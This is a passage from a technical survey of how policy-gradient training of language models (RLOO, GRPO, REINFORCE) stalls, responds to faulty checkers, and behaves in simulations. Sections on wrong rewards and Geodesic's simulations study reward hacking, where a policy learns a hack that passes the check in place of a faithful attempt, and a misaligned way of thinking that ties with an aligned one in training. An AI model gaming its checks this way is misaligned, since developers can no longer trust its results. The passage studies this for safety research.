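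Other worst cases depend on the number of outputs, k. Lattimore reports a 2025 result by Baudry and colleagues that, for any step size above about 3.3/(k − 1), some problem with a gap of at least 1/2 has regret that grows at least as fast as n^(2/3). The result describes only the limit of very long runs. In that limit it would leave no usable step size for a language model, but Lattimore's own bound allows larger steps when the length of the run is fixed in advance. He also notes that Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in the 2023 paper's regret argument. The corrected argument probably gives regret that grows like a power of log n instead of log n.

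### Groups of eight around a mediocre output

None of these bounds describes RLOO on a policy that has already stalled, but we can calculate this case directly. Suppose the best output, with reward 1, has probability 0.001, and the mediocre one, with reward 0.8, has the rest. A group of eight contains the best output with probability 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%. In all other groups the eight rewards are equal, so each output's baseline equals its own reward and the policy does not change. On average, 125 groups are sampled before the first one that changes the policy. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. This avoids using updates on those groups, but sampling must still continue until a useful group appears.

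When a group does include the best output, that output's RLOO advantage is 0.2, and the seven mediocre ones have −0.029 each. Averaged over the group, the best output's logit rises by 0.025η and the mediocre one's falls by 0.025η, so the log of their probability ratio rises by 0.05η. Doubling the best output's odds therefore takes about 14 such groups when η is 1. Reaching equal probability takes roughly 2,600 groups in total, or about 21,000 sampled outputs, while exact gradients with the same step size take about 2,500 steps. At this probability, sampling hardly changes the average length of the escape, but progress comes in small jumps separated by long pauses, and the duration varies from run to run.

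Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 doesn't reduce the number of updates needed to escape either. About 6% of groups of 64 contain the best output, but a single copy then counts for one sixty-fourth of the update instead of one eighth, so average progress per update is the same. Progress is smoother, but each update needs eight times as many samples.

A run may never sample the best output if that output is rare enough. At a probability of one in a million, a run of 100,000 groups of eight misses it 45% of the time. The best output makes no progress in those runs, so all of the average gain comes from the other 55%. A run of 10,000 groups misses it about 92% of the time, so the typical run of that length gains nothing, even though the average over many runs still rises.

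### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's normalisation has a large effect on exactly these lucky groups. Suppose one output in a group of G has a reward higher than the others by d. The group mean lies d/G above the common reward, so the lone better output exceeds it by d(G − 1)/G. The standard deviation of the group is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other gives

advantage = √(G − 1)

and d has cancelled. In a group of eight the lone better output gets an advantage of 2.65, whether it beats the others by 0.2 or by 0.0001. A lone worse output gets −2.65 in the same way.

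The next table compares the two methods on groups of eight outputs, seven of which are mediocre. It gives the change in each logit for η = 1, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1.

| The eighth output | Method | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | RLOO | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Best | GRPO | +0.331 | −0.331 | 0 |
| Bad | RLOO | 0 | +0.225 | −0.225 |
| Bad | GRPO | 0 | +0.331 | −0.331 |

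Under RLOO, one draw of the bad output lowers the ratio of the best output's probability to the mediocre one's by 4.5 times as much as one draw of the best output raises it. The best output therefore gains on the mediocre one on average only if it is at least 4.5 times as likely as the bad one, which is the threshold Mei and Osband found for exact gradients near the corner. Under GRPO, a best draw raises the ratio by 0.661 and a bad draw lowers it by 0.331, so the threshold drops to one half and no longer depends on the rewards. The calculation assumes that both outputs are rare enough that a group seldom contains more than one of them, and it leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and any division by text length.

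GRPO also shortens the escape from a corner where only the mediocre and the best output remain. If the best output starts with probability 0.001 and η = 1, each group that contains it nearly doubles its odds, and it becomes as likely as the mediocre output after roughly 260 groups instead of 2,600. Almost half of those 260 groups pass before the best output is first sampled, and no normalisation can shorten that wait.

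If a bad output is still present, the best output first loses probability, as it does with exact gradients. The two methods' leading-order equations differ only in their constants. For the rewards above and groups of eight, the best output's lowest probability is about nine times higher under GRPO, and recovery from it is about 120 times faster. But under both methods, the recovery time still grows like 1/p² as the best output's starting probability p shrinks.

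These gains come from a biased update. The drawback is that a reward gap of 0.0001 caused only by an error in a reward model produces as large an update as a real improvement.

Formulas that assume infinitely large groups overstate how much GRPO helps rare outputs. Suk and Duan write GRPO's average update as the ordinary update divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.032, so dividing by it should strengthen the update about 32 times. In a group of eight, GRPO multiplies the weight of a lone success by only 2.65, because eight samples are too few to estimate such a low success rate.

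Their theorems concern a different way of getting stuck, because answers are only right or wrong and no output is mediocre. They show that a fixed step size can still leave the success rate short of 100%. Each update changes the log-odds of success by the step size times a measure of how well the update points from wrong answers towards right ones, plus or minus an error proportional to the square of the step size. When that measure becomes too small for the chosen step size, progress stops or reverses.

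### Damping rare failures

Another way to change the update is to treat rare successes and rare failures differently. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each sampled output's term by

σ(A(y) × (−log π(y)) / τ)

where σ is the logistic function and τ is a temperature that he sets to 1. The factor is close to 1 for a rare output with a large positive advantage, close to 0 for a rare output with a large negative one, and about one half for an output that the policy already expects.

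Suppose a policy near the mediocre corner draws a best output that has probability 0.001 and advantage 0.2. The factor is 0.80, so the best output keeps most of its term. For a bad output with probability 0.01 and advantage −1.8, the factor is 0.00025, which nearly eliminates the push that bad draws give to the mediocre output. The rule still depends on drawing the best output.

Osband proves that on a single prompt with one correct answer and equally likely wrong ones, the factor reduces the noise around the average update direction without changing that direction. This benefit fades as the batch grows. Osband also proves that across several prompts, the factor changes the average direction by giving less of the update to prompts the policy already solves. This effect remains even with infinitely many samples. For this reason, *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026)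 calls the rule deliberately biased.

He tested both effects by training a small network to classify handwritten digits using only right-or-wrong feedback on each guess. With one guess per image and a baseline taken from the network's own probabilities, the new rule reached the error level that ordinary policy gradient approached only as the number of guesses grew without limit. This feedback has only two reward levels, so the experiment doesn't test whether the rule escapes a mediocre output.

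Mei and Osband's escape proof covers mediocre outputs but assumes exact gradients. They find that the factor has to include the output's rarity. If it depended on advantage alone, bad outputs would keep a fixed share of their weight however rare they became, and the proof would fail. They also construct an exact case in which prompts share parameters and the rule stops at a suboptimal policy.

### Where the theorems stop

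No theorem here gives the length of a stall for ordinary policy gradient with sampled groups, a group baseline, at least three levels of reward and a rare best output. The proofs that noise can lengthen a stall or make it permanent concern natural policy gradient, or noisy rewards with a large step size. For REINFORCE and RLOO with small steps, noise leaves the average update unchanged, which suggests that it mainly makes the stall's length random, as long as the best output keeps appearing in the samples. No proof so far shows that sampling noise by itself shortens a stall. The stall is shorter in the GRPO calculation because the average update is different.

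In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing theorem. They construct a problem with separate logits in which the starting policy needs at most six samples, on average, to produce a best output. Exact-gradient REINFORCE makes the best output exponentially rare before it recovers, even with a KL penalty towards the starting policy. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to come near the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best output has become rare. They expect the collapse to persist under sampling noise because the construction is simple, but they don't prove it.

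They prove a guarantee with sampled outputs for a modified algorithm. It keeps the KL penalty strong and regularly replaces the reference model with the latest policy, so each stage makes a small, safe improvement. The number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best reward grows in proportion to 1/ε³ and to the average number of samples that the starting policy needs to produce a best output, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee assumes that every output has a vector of d known features and that the reward is a linear function of them. The number of samples also grows with d, which equals the number of possible outputs when each output has its own logit.

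## Proofs about wrong rewards: which errors slow training and which speed it up

The theorems in the last two sections assume that training scores every output correctly, apart from unbiased noise. Real checkers and reward models also make biased mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts 58 studies of faulty checkers using a distinction from Egashira and colleagues between random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property, such as format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce more of the outputs that systematic errors favour, but it can't exploit random errors in this way.

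### Random errors

Suppose each output is scored as r(y) + ξ, where ξ is fresh noise that averages zero for every output. Each output's expected score is still r(y) and the policy's average is still V, so the average REINFORCE step is still ηπ(y)[r(y) − V]. The same holds for RLOO, since the noise in the other outputs' scores averages out of the baseline. The noise does make individual steps more erratic.

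Noise that averages zero may stop doing so once the scores are processed. For example, if the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, noise adds or subtracts 0.3 with equal chance, and the scores are then clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the expected scores become 0.85, 0.75 and −0.85. This halves the gap between the best and the mediocre output. When the policy almost always produces the mediocre output, the best output must now be 8 times as likely as the bad one, instead of 4.5 times, before it gains on the mediocre one.

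A right-or-wrong reward can't have zero-mean noise at all, because errors can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. Let a be the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the expected score of an output with true reward r as

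b + (1 − a − b) r

The policy's average score is b + (1 − a − b)V by the same formula. Subtracting it removes b and leaves

expected advantage = (1 − a − b) [r(y) − V]

If a checker rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones, every expected advantage shrinks to 0.7 of its true size, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Gradient flow then follows the same path as it would with an error-free checker but takes 1.43 times as long. When the error rates sum to 1, the average update is zero, and when they sum to more than 1, training moves toward wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this factor J and conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its outcome, as long as J is positive.

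The argument extends to graded rewards if random error turns each reward r into an expected score of c + kr, with k above zero. A stall near a mediocre output then lasts 1/k times as long. The ratio of 4.5 doesn't change, because it compares two reward gaps that shrink by the same factor.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this by making false positives more damaging than false negatives when correct outputs are rare. Suppose correct outputs have probability 0.001 and the group size is eight. With a perfect checker, a lone correct output has an advantage of 2.65. If the checker rejects 10% of correct outputs, the expected advantage falls to 2.38, in line with J = 0.9. If it accepts 10% of wrong outputs instead, J is again 0.9, but the expected advantage falls to 2.09 because a correct output now often shares its group with falsely accepted ones. In Rad and colleagues'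 formula for very large groups, these false positives reduce the advantage about tenfold.

False negatives matter more late in training. Rad and colleagues find that under GRPO with a perfect checker, the probability of wrong answers eventually falls like 1/t². If the checker rejects any fixed share of correct outputs, that probability falls only like 1/t. The rejections keep the standard deviation of the rewards from shrinking as the policy improves, so dividing by it no longer strengthens the update.

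Under a KL penalty, random errors also change the final policy. Halving the reward while keeping β fixed has the same effect as doubling β. Suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.5. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then normalises. It is right 45% of the time with a perfect checker but only 23% of the time with J = 0.5, and longer training doesn't help.

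Someone who knows the error rates a and b can undo the shrinkage. Cai and colleagues replace the observed score with (score − b)/(1 − a − b), which equals the true reward on average. With exact gradients and no penalty, this amounts to a larger step size. Under GRPO, the correction has no effect if applied before normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any fixed shift or rescaling. They therefore use the corrected score in place of the normalised advantage. Their second version, which needs only a, weights accepted outputs by a and rejected ones by a − 1. Correct outputs then get a weight of zero on average and gain probability only because wrong ones lose it.

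### Errors that repeat on similar outputs

A reward model, by contrast, computes its score from the text, so it makes the same error whenever the policy produces the same text, and probably a similar error on similar texts. The update can therefore point in the wrong direction even when the average error rate seems harmless.

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are correct and the checker always accepts them. Another 10% are wrong but open with a confident phrase, and the checker accepts 60% of those. It accepts 4.5% of the remaining wrong outputs. Overall, it accepts about 10% of wrong outputs, so J, the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.9. If the errors were spread evenly across wrong outputs, every wrong output would have a below-average expected score and would lose probability relative to the correct ones. Instead, the average score is 0.11 and outputs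 with the phrase have an advantage of 0.49. If each of the three classes had one logit, the logit for outputs with the phrase would rise at a rate of 0.049, and the logit for correct outputs at 0.009.

The damage depends on the product of probability and advantage, as the exact update does. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic tasks, the loss of accuracy tracked a trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the policy produced that trigger at the start.

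A wrong answer key also causes systematic error, because the checker rewards the same wrong answer and rejects the right one every time the prompt comes up. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier claims that training tolerates such labels. It argues that training seemed to tolerate them mainly because some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct.

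Another systematic error gives mediocre outputs the same score as the best ones. For example, a mathematics checker that looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish a muddled solution from a rigorous one. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO's average update, the policy converges to whichever kind of accepted answer was most common at the start. If that is the muddled solution, more training on the same reward will not move the policy away from it, so this is not a stall in the sense of the earlier proofs.

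Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors that depend on content violate their assumptions, and show that their corrections leave a bias when such errors occur. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-based updates the field's largest gap, though such a theory does exist for exact gradients.

### Which wrong scores matter

Shang and colleagues classify errors by how they affect the growth of the ground truth reward. Harmful errors slow or reverse it, benign errors hardly affect it, and beneficial errors speed it up. The next table shows four of their cases in the five-output example. In that example, the best output has reward 1 and probability 0.05, the mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.5, and each of the three bad ones has reward −1 and probability 0.15. The changes are per unit of time at the start of training. The last column assumes exact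 gradients, a separate logit for each output and no KL penalty.

| Error | Change in best output's probability | Change in true average reward | Eventual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0043 | +0.23 | Best output |
| One bad output scores −0.5 | −0.0038 | +0.21 | Best output |
| The mediocre output scores −1 | +0.0061 | −0.0085 | Best output |
| One bad output scores 1.5 | −0.0020 | +0.12 | That bad output |
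| The output scoring 0.8 is really worth −1 | −0.0043 | −0.0085 | Best output |

**A wrong score below the starting average** is usually benign. Raising one bad output's score to −0.5 lifts the average to 0.075, so that output still has a negative advantage and loses probability. Its score stays below the average because the average proxy reward never falls under gradient flow. The exception is when the best output gets the wrong low score, because training then lowers its probability too.

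Such errors can still change the length of a stall. If all three bad outputs scored −0.5, the ranking would be the same, but near the corner the best output would need to be only 3.25 times as likely as the bad ones to gain on the mediocre one. A reward model that ranks everything correctly but is too harsh on bad outputs raises the required ratio, which can lengthen the stall.

Shared features weaken the claim further. Suppose all feature vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, except that one bad output's vector has an inner product of 0.9 with the mediocre output's. The bad output's own term lowers its logit at a rate of 0.15, but the mediocre output's term raises it at a rate of 0.36. The bad output gains probability despite its negative advantage.

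**A low score for a mediocre output** is the beneficial error behind the theorem on stalls. In the table, it is the only error that makes the best output more likely from the start. It also lowers the true average reward at first, because training moves probability away from an output worth 0.8 before the best output has gained much. The theorem is about how long training takes to get close to the best reward, so a run that stops early may do better with the correct score. The error can do more harm with sampled gradients. If the best output never appears in a group, every score in the group is −1 and the policy learns nothing, whereas the correct score would at least have brought the true average reward to 0.8.

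The benefit of the low score also depends on how similar the two outputs are. If the feature vectors of the best and the mediocre output have an inner product of 0.5, raising the mediocre output's logit also raises the best output's. The best output then gains 0.0046 per unit of time with correct scores, compared with 0.0037 if the mediocre output scores −1. The low score stops helping, at least at the start of training, once the inner product exceeds about 0.46. Shang and colleagues prove that for extremely similar outputs, training may not reach the best output unless the mediocre output gets its mediocre score. For a negative inner product, they prove a longer stall than in the theorem with separate logits.

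**A top score for a bad output** leads to reward hacking. If one bad output scores 1.5, the policy eventually produces it every time, and the average proxy reward approaches 1.5 while the true average approaches −1. The true average rises at first because the other two bad outputs become less likely, so a short run would not reveal the problem.

In this idealised setting, the final policy depends only on which output has the highest proxy score, so a reward model can be right about almost every output and still be hacked. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the success rate above the reference model's. Gupta and Joshi point out that this result also covers false positives, since success there means acceptance by the checker. A KL penalty limits the hacking. With β = 1, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives the falsely top-scored output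 about a third of the probability instead of all of it.

**A middling score for a common bad output** slows training, even though the score is too low to cause reward hacking. Shang and colleagues' Corollary 1 reuses the theorem on stalls with the two rewards exchanged. The proxy gives one common bad output a middling score, while the ground truth rates it as low as the other bad outputs. The theorem's two time bounds therefore swap, so training is slow on the proxy and fast on the ground truth.

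In the table's last row, the proxy scores are the same as with no error, so the policy follows the same path. It stalls near an output that the proxy scores at 0.8 but that is really worth −1. Because proxy reward is high and true reward is low during the stall, it could look like reward hacking. But the proxy ranks the best output highest, so further training eventually raises true reward, whereas in actual reward hacking it lowers true reward.

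The corollary assumes the theorem's conditions on the starting policy, so strictly speaking, it applies only to a model that almost always makes the same mistake.

When training follows one reward, the average of another changes at a rate equal to the inner product of their gradients. Swapping the rewards doesn't change this product, so the third and fifth rows show the same drop in the true average.

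### Errors on improbable outputs

Shang and colleagues' other benign error is a wrong score for an output that the starting policy rarely produces. In the exact update, an output's term is proportional to its probability, so its score can have little influence while it is rare. Their Proposition 2 turns this into a guarantee. Let Δ be the largest error in any score and B the length of the longest feature vector. If the wrongly scored outputs together start with probability of at most

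2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

then until time T, the policies trained on the proxy and on the ground truth differ by at most ε. The difference is measured in total variation, so no set of outputs is more than ε likelier under one policy than under the other.

The proof first shows that the total probability of the wrongly scored set grows slowly while it is small, so the two gradients stay close. Even a small difference between the gradients can move the two policies apart, and the proof allows this divergence to grow exponentially, which is where exp(10B²T) comes from.

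This factor limits the guarantee to very short runs. With unit features, errors of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the wrongly scored outputs can hold at most about 10^(−6) of the probability for a run that ends at time 1. Each extra unit of time divides this limit by about 22,000, so for a run that ends at time 5 it is about 4 × 10^(−24). In the five-output example, the average reward initially rises at 0.23 per unit of time, so training has barely begun at time 1, and a stall can last millions of units.

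A rare error can take much longer to have an effect than the time Proposition 2 covers. Suppose a policy almost always gives an output worth 0.8, which the proxy scores correctly. With probability 10^(−6), it gives a bad output worth −1, which the proxy scores at 1. Proposition 2 covers this error only up to time 0.92. But if each output has its own logit, the bad output's probability x grows at a rate of roughly 0.4x², so it takes about 2.5 million units of time to become common. The error is harmless in practice until then, but it later becomes reward hacking because the bad output has the highest proxy score.

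An error on a rare output is therefore benign only for a limited time, though in simple cases the proposition greatly understates that time. The proposition also applies to the best output. If the best output is rare enough, scoring it correctly or badly produces almost the same policy until training has run for a long time.

Many rare outputs together are a more serious problem for language models, because the limit applies to the total probability of all wrongly scored outputs. Ten thousand texts with probability 10^(−6) each have a total probability of 1%, about 11,000 times the limit for time 1. There are some 10^470 possible short texts, so almost every text is improbable, and the rarity of each wrongly scored one is no evidence that a reward model's errors are benign.

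Such a set grows faster when its texts share features. If each text has its own logit, that logit moves at 10^(−6) times its advantage. If all ten thousand have the same unit feature vector, their terms add up in every logit, which then moves at 0.01 times the advantage. The set then behaves like one output with a probability of 1%. Texts that share an opening phrase or a style that the reward model overrates are probably closer to the second case, because the same parameters produce them.

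With sampling, a reward error on a single rare output has no effect on training until the policy first draws that output. Under GRPO, that first draw can already produce a large update.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward can slow training without a single ranking error. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any prompt and any reward function, the length of the exact gradient is at most

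6Lγ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the output length in tokens and γ measures how strongly the parameters can move the model's logits. The standard deviation is taken over the current policy's outputs. If the policy almost always gives outputs with the same score, the gradient is small, even if that score is poor.

When each output has its own logit, the squared length of the gradient is Σ π(y)²A(y)². This can't exceed Σ π(y)A(y)², the variance of the reward, so a low variance means a small gradient. An output with a large advantage but little probability adds almost nothing to the gradient. The general bound covers language models that share parameters across outputs, but its constants are loose. With 100 tokens and a reward standard deviation of 0.001, it comes to 6γ, so it is more useful for its scaling than for its numerical value.

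A policy that nearly always produces a single output is a special case of low reward variance. Razin and colleagues considered it unlikely in language models, whose outputs vary a good deal, but their result doesn't require it, since a thousand differently worded answers with the same score have zero reward variance. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each of its iterations. Supervised fine-tuning on a good answer avoids the problem of small gradients, because with separate logits its gradient on that answer's logit is 1 − π(y), which is close to 1 when the answer is rare.

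In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues use the bound on the gradient to derive a lower bound on training time. They show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether measured by the proxy or the ground truth, is therefore at least of order (variance)^(−1/3), where the variance is taken at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this variance a thousandfold makes the minimum time ten times longer.

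Accuracy in their work is the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. They prove that for any starting policy with a separate logit for each output, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The simplest slow example is to multiply every score by 0.001, which keeps every ranking but makes gradient flow a thousand times slower.

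A larger step size would undo that change if scores were compressed equally on all prompts. If only some prompts had compressed scores, neither a larger step size nor an optimiser such as Adam would help, because both rescale the gradient of the whole batch. GRPO's division rescales each prompt separately, unless all the scores in a group are equal, but it enlarges the reward model's errors along with its real distinctions.

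Different policies may need different reward models for the same reason. If a reward model scores four answers at 1, −1, 0 and 0, the reward variance is 1 for a policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two, but zero for a policy that splits it between the last two. The second policy gets no gradient, even if one of its answers is much better than the other. An accuracy figure calculated without reference to the policy can't show this difference.

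Variance and beneficial errors are separate reasons why a reward's accuracy can be misleading. In the five-output example, scoring the mediocre output at −1 makes three of the ten pairs wrong. The policy moves toward the best output from the start under this 70% accurate reward but stalls under the fully accurate one, even though the fully accurate reward has higher variance at the start.

The 2023 bound applies at every moment, so it describes the stall once the variance has collapsed. When the mediocre output has probability 0.999 and a bad output has the rest, the average reward rises by only about 0.000006 per unit of time. Measuring the variance during training would reveal this collapse, but the variance is also near zero when a policy has converged to the best output. Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of how high the reward could go. Random errors in the scores can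 also hide the collapse, because they add to the measured variance without changing the average update.

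## Simulations that compare exact and sampled gradients

Simulations can test questions that the theorems on sampling leave open, because researchers can train a policy with a few possible outputs twice from the same start, once with exact gradients and once with gradients estimated from samples. Shang and colleagues made this comparison with five outputs, and Geodesic made it with three.

### Five outputs with exact gradients

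The five-output example used so far has the same rewards and starting probabilities as one of Shang and colleagues' runs. In all their runs, the mediocre output starts at probability 0.5, the best output starts at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, and the three bad outputs share the rest. Each output has its own logit, and each step adds 0.1 times the exact gradient to the logits.

From each start they trained once with the correct rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and once with the mediocre output also scoring −1. With the correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated there, whereas it moved straight to the best output when the mediocre one scored −1. The difference in training time was larger for starts that gave the best output a lower probability.

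Solving the gradient-flow equations for the same six cases shows roughly how large that difference is:

| Best output's start | Its lowest probability, correct rewards | Steps until it reaches 0.5, correct rewards | Steps until it reaches 0.5, mediocre output scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 1,400 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 11,000 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 340,000 | 90 |

Halving the starting value from 0.10 to 0.05 makes the stall about 30 times longer, but it makes the run with the low score less than twice as long. None of the three starting values meets the conditions of the theorem on stalls.

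The run that starts at 0.15 also shows that the first step poorly predicts later changes. The best output's probability barely changes at first, but then falls to 0.06 as the mediocre output's probability grows.

### One sample per step

Shang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with REINFORCE. At each step, they drew a single output and weighted the update by its raw reward, with no baseline and the same step size of 0.1. The mediocre output again delayed training when it scored 0.8.

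We would expect that from the unbiased average step, but the noise in these runs is large. Suppose only the best and the mediocre output are left and the best one is rare. Each draw of the best output raises its log-odds against the mediocre one by 0.2. The many mediocre draws before the next such draw lower the log-odds by about 0.16 on average, because without a baseline, the reward of 0.8 on each mediocre draw raises the mediocre output's logit. The net gain is about 0.04 per draw of the best output.

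At that rate, the odds grow 2.7-fold after about 25 draws of the best output. Over the same number of steps, the count of such draws typically varies by five either way, which changes the log-odds by 1.0, as much as the expected gain. Two sampled runs from the same start can therefore stall for very different lengths of time. A baseline of 0.8 would remove most of this noise without changing the average progress, because mediocre draws would have no effect and each draw of the best output would add 0.04 to the log-odds.

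Shang and colleagues don't report how many runs the sampled experiment included. The experiment is good evidence that a stall can persist under sampling, but weak evidence about how often this happens or how long the stall lasts. They also kept the group size at one, the number of outputs at five and the step size at 0.1 throughout, and never added a baseline.

The missing baseline also affects the low-score runs. When REINFORCE samples the mediocre output and it scores −1, the update lowers that output's logit even if the best output has never been sampled, whereas RLOO makes no update when all the scores in a group are equal. The low-score runs may therefore be slower with the group methods used in language-model training.

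### Similar and opposed outputs

In another set of runs, Shang and colleagues gave the best and the mediocre output related features. The best output started at 0.05 and the mediocre one at 0.5. The best output's feature vector had length 1.5, and all the others had length 1. Only the inner product between the best and mediocre outputs' vectors varied between runs. The two middle columns below follow from the update formula, and the last column describes the runs.

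| Inner product | Best output's logit speed at the start | Change in its probability per unit time | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | −0.001 | Stalled near the mediocre output |
| −1.06 | −0.31 | −0.020 | Stalled for longer |
| 1.06 | 0.54 | +0.018 | Milder attraction, and the best output still won |

They chose the length of 1.5 to meet the conditions of their theorem on similar outputs, and saw the same trends when every vector had length 1.

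These runs used only exact gradients, so they don't test sampled gradients with shared features, which may be the most useful combination for language models. With shared features, a sampled update can specifically raise or lower the logit of an output it didn't draw. At the start of training, a REINFORCE step of size 0.1 that draws the mediocre output raises the best output's logit by about 0.03 if their features are similar and lowers it by about 0.05 if they are opposed. Half of all draws at the start are of the mediocre output, so the best output's logit could rise or fall a lot before training ever samples that output.

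### Two actions with the same reward

Geodesic used RLOO, which is closer to practice than REINFORCE without a baseline, on a policy with three possible actions. In its first simulations, two actions had the same high reward and the third had a lower one. With the full gradient, the high-reward action that was more likely at the start came to dominate.

For the sampled version, Geodesic started the two good actions at equal probability. The full gradient would keep them equal, but the sampled runs ended at different mixtures of the two, depending on which action the policy happened to draw early. The final mixtures varied more with small groups and large steps than with large groups and a greater number of small steps.

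A single sampled group can break the symmetry between the two good actions. Suppose each has reward 1 and probability 0.1, and the third action has reward 0. If a group of four contains one good action and three failures, that good action's logit rises by a quarter of the step size and the other's doesn't change. With a step size of 1, the odds between the two go from 1:1 to 1.28:1, so the sampled one is more likely than the other to appear in the next group.

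Geodesic changed the group size, step size and number of steps together, so the plots don't separate their effects. For small steps, the random part of the log-odds after a fixed amount of training is proportional to √(η/K), where η is the step size and K is the group size. Doubling the group size should therefore narrow the spread about as much as halving the step size and taking twice as many steps.

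Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that under gradient flow the likelier of two equally good options keeps gaining on the other. Geodesic gives a shorter proof. Let outputs i and j share the highest reward, and let i start out likelier. They have the same advantage A, which is positive as long as some worse output has any probability. Each logit moves at probability times advantage, so

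d/dt ln(π(i)/π(j)) = A [π(i) − π(j)]

The right-hand side is positive at the start, so the ratio rises. Under the equation, the ratio cannot fall while it is above 1, so it never returns to 1 and keeps increasing for as long as training continues.

The takeover is slow because A shrinks as the worse outputs disappear. With a single worse output, the odds eventually grow only like the square root of training time, so a hundred times more training multiplies them by ten. Under RLOO, the takeover can stop altogether, because once the worse outputs are too rare to be sampled, every group is a tie and the policy stays at its current mixture.

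This lock-in differs from a stall near a mediocre output, where the best output always has the larger advantage and exact-gradient training eventually reaches it. Here the two outputs have equal rewards and therefore equal advantages, so no difference in reward ever pushes training back toward the one that fell behind.

A small reward gap behaves almost like a tie. Suppose only two outputs are left and the better one starts at odds of 1 to 100. With a gap of 0.2, exact gradients make the two equally likely after about 270 units of time. With a gap of 0.001, this takes about 55,000 units, and with no gap it never happens.

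With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty keeps tied outputs in the same proportions as the reference model. This would help when the tied outputs differ on the ground truth, as the rigorous and muddled solutions did. Geodesic's simulations don't include a KL penalty.

The proofs that REINFORCE converges exclude ties, although *Small steps no more* conjectures that the algorithm works there as well.

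The tied options can be whole ways of behaving as well as single outputs. Barzdukas and colleagues consider a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours and learns only their weights, so each behaviour acts like one output whose reward is the behaviour's average reward over the training prompts. Geodesic simulated a policy with an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that succeed equally often in training. Three runs that started with different shares of the two looked identical throughout training. On new tasks, where the two ways of thinking led to different actions, only the run that had started with more of the aligned one behaved well.

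### A lower-scoring action that wins first

Geodesic's other simulations give the two useful actions different rewards. One is a faithful attempt at the task, which succeeds 80% of the time and has reward 0.8. The other is a hack that always passes the check and has reward 1. Failure has reward 0. The hack is best only by the proxy, so a developer would want training to stall for a long time on the faithful action.

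With exact gradients and equal starting probabilities, the policy went to the hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the faithful action first. The update formula gives the dividing line. The hack gains on the faithful action whenever

π(hack) / π(faithful) > (0.8 − V) / (1 − V)

where V is the current average reward. While failures dominate, the right-hand side is about 0.8, so the hack can be somewhat rarer than the faithful action and still gain on it. When V reaches 0.5, the ratio it needs has dropped to 0.6.

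Learning the faithful action first protects the policy only temporarily. Once failures are rare, V approaches 0.8 and the required ratio approaches zero, so the exact gradient points from the faithful action towards the hack. Geodesic suggests testing this in its interactive version by changing the number of update steps. A run that starts on the faithful side settles there if it has few steps, but with more steps the same path turns sharply towards the hack.

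Sampling made it harder to predict which action a run would settle on first. With small groups and large steps, several starting points each led to a wide range of final policies. Even from starts where the exact-gradient run stayed on the faithful action throughout, some sampled runs drew the hack early and learned it. Noise can therefore shorten a stall in an individual run. This is consistent with an unbiased average step, since other runs from the same start draw the hack less often than expected and stall longer.

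Given the convergence proofs for REINFORCE, sampled runs should also reach the higher reward eventually, but this can take a great many steps. In a four-action simulation in *Small steps no more*, some runs with large step sizes were still stuck after a million steps.

The simulation simplifies training by giving the faithful action a constant reward of 0.8. In real training, a faithful attempt would score 1 on the prompts the model can solve and 0 on the rest. The two actions would tie on 80% of prompts, and only the hack would score on the other 20%. If all prompts share the same logits, the average update is the same as in the simulation, so the exact-gradient results hold. The sampled runs would be noisier.

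Geodesic predicts that GRPO will behave much like RLOO. That may hold for ties, but GRPO probably makes the policy turn to the hack earlier. Once the policy almost always chooses the faithful action, the hack gains on it under RLOO only if the hack is at least twice as likely as failure. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the hack need only be half as likely as failure.

### Many outputs and learned rewards

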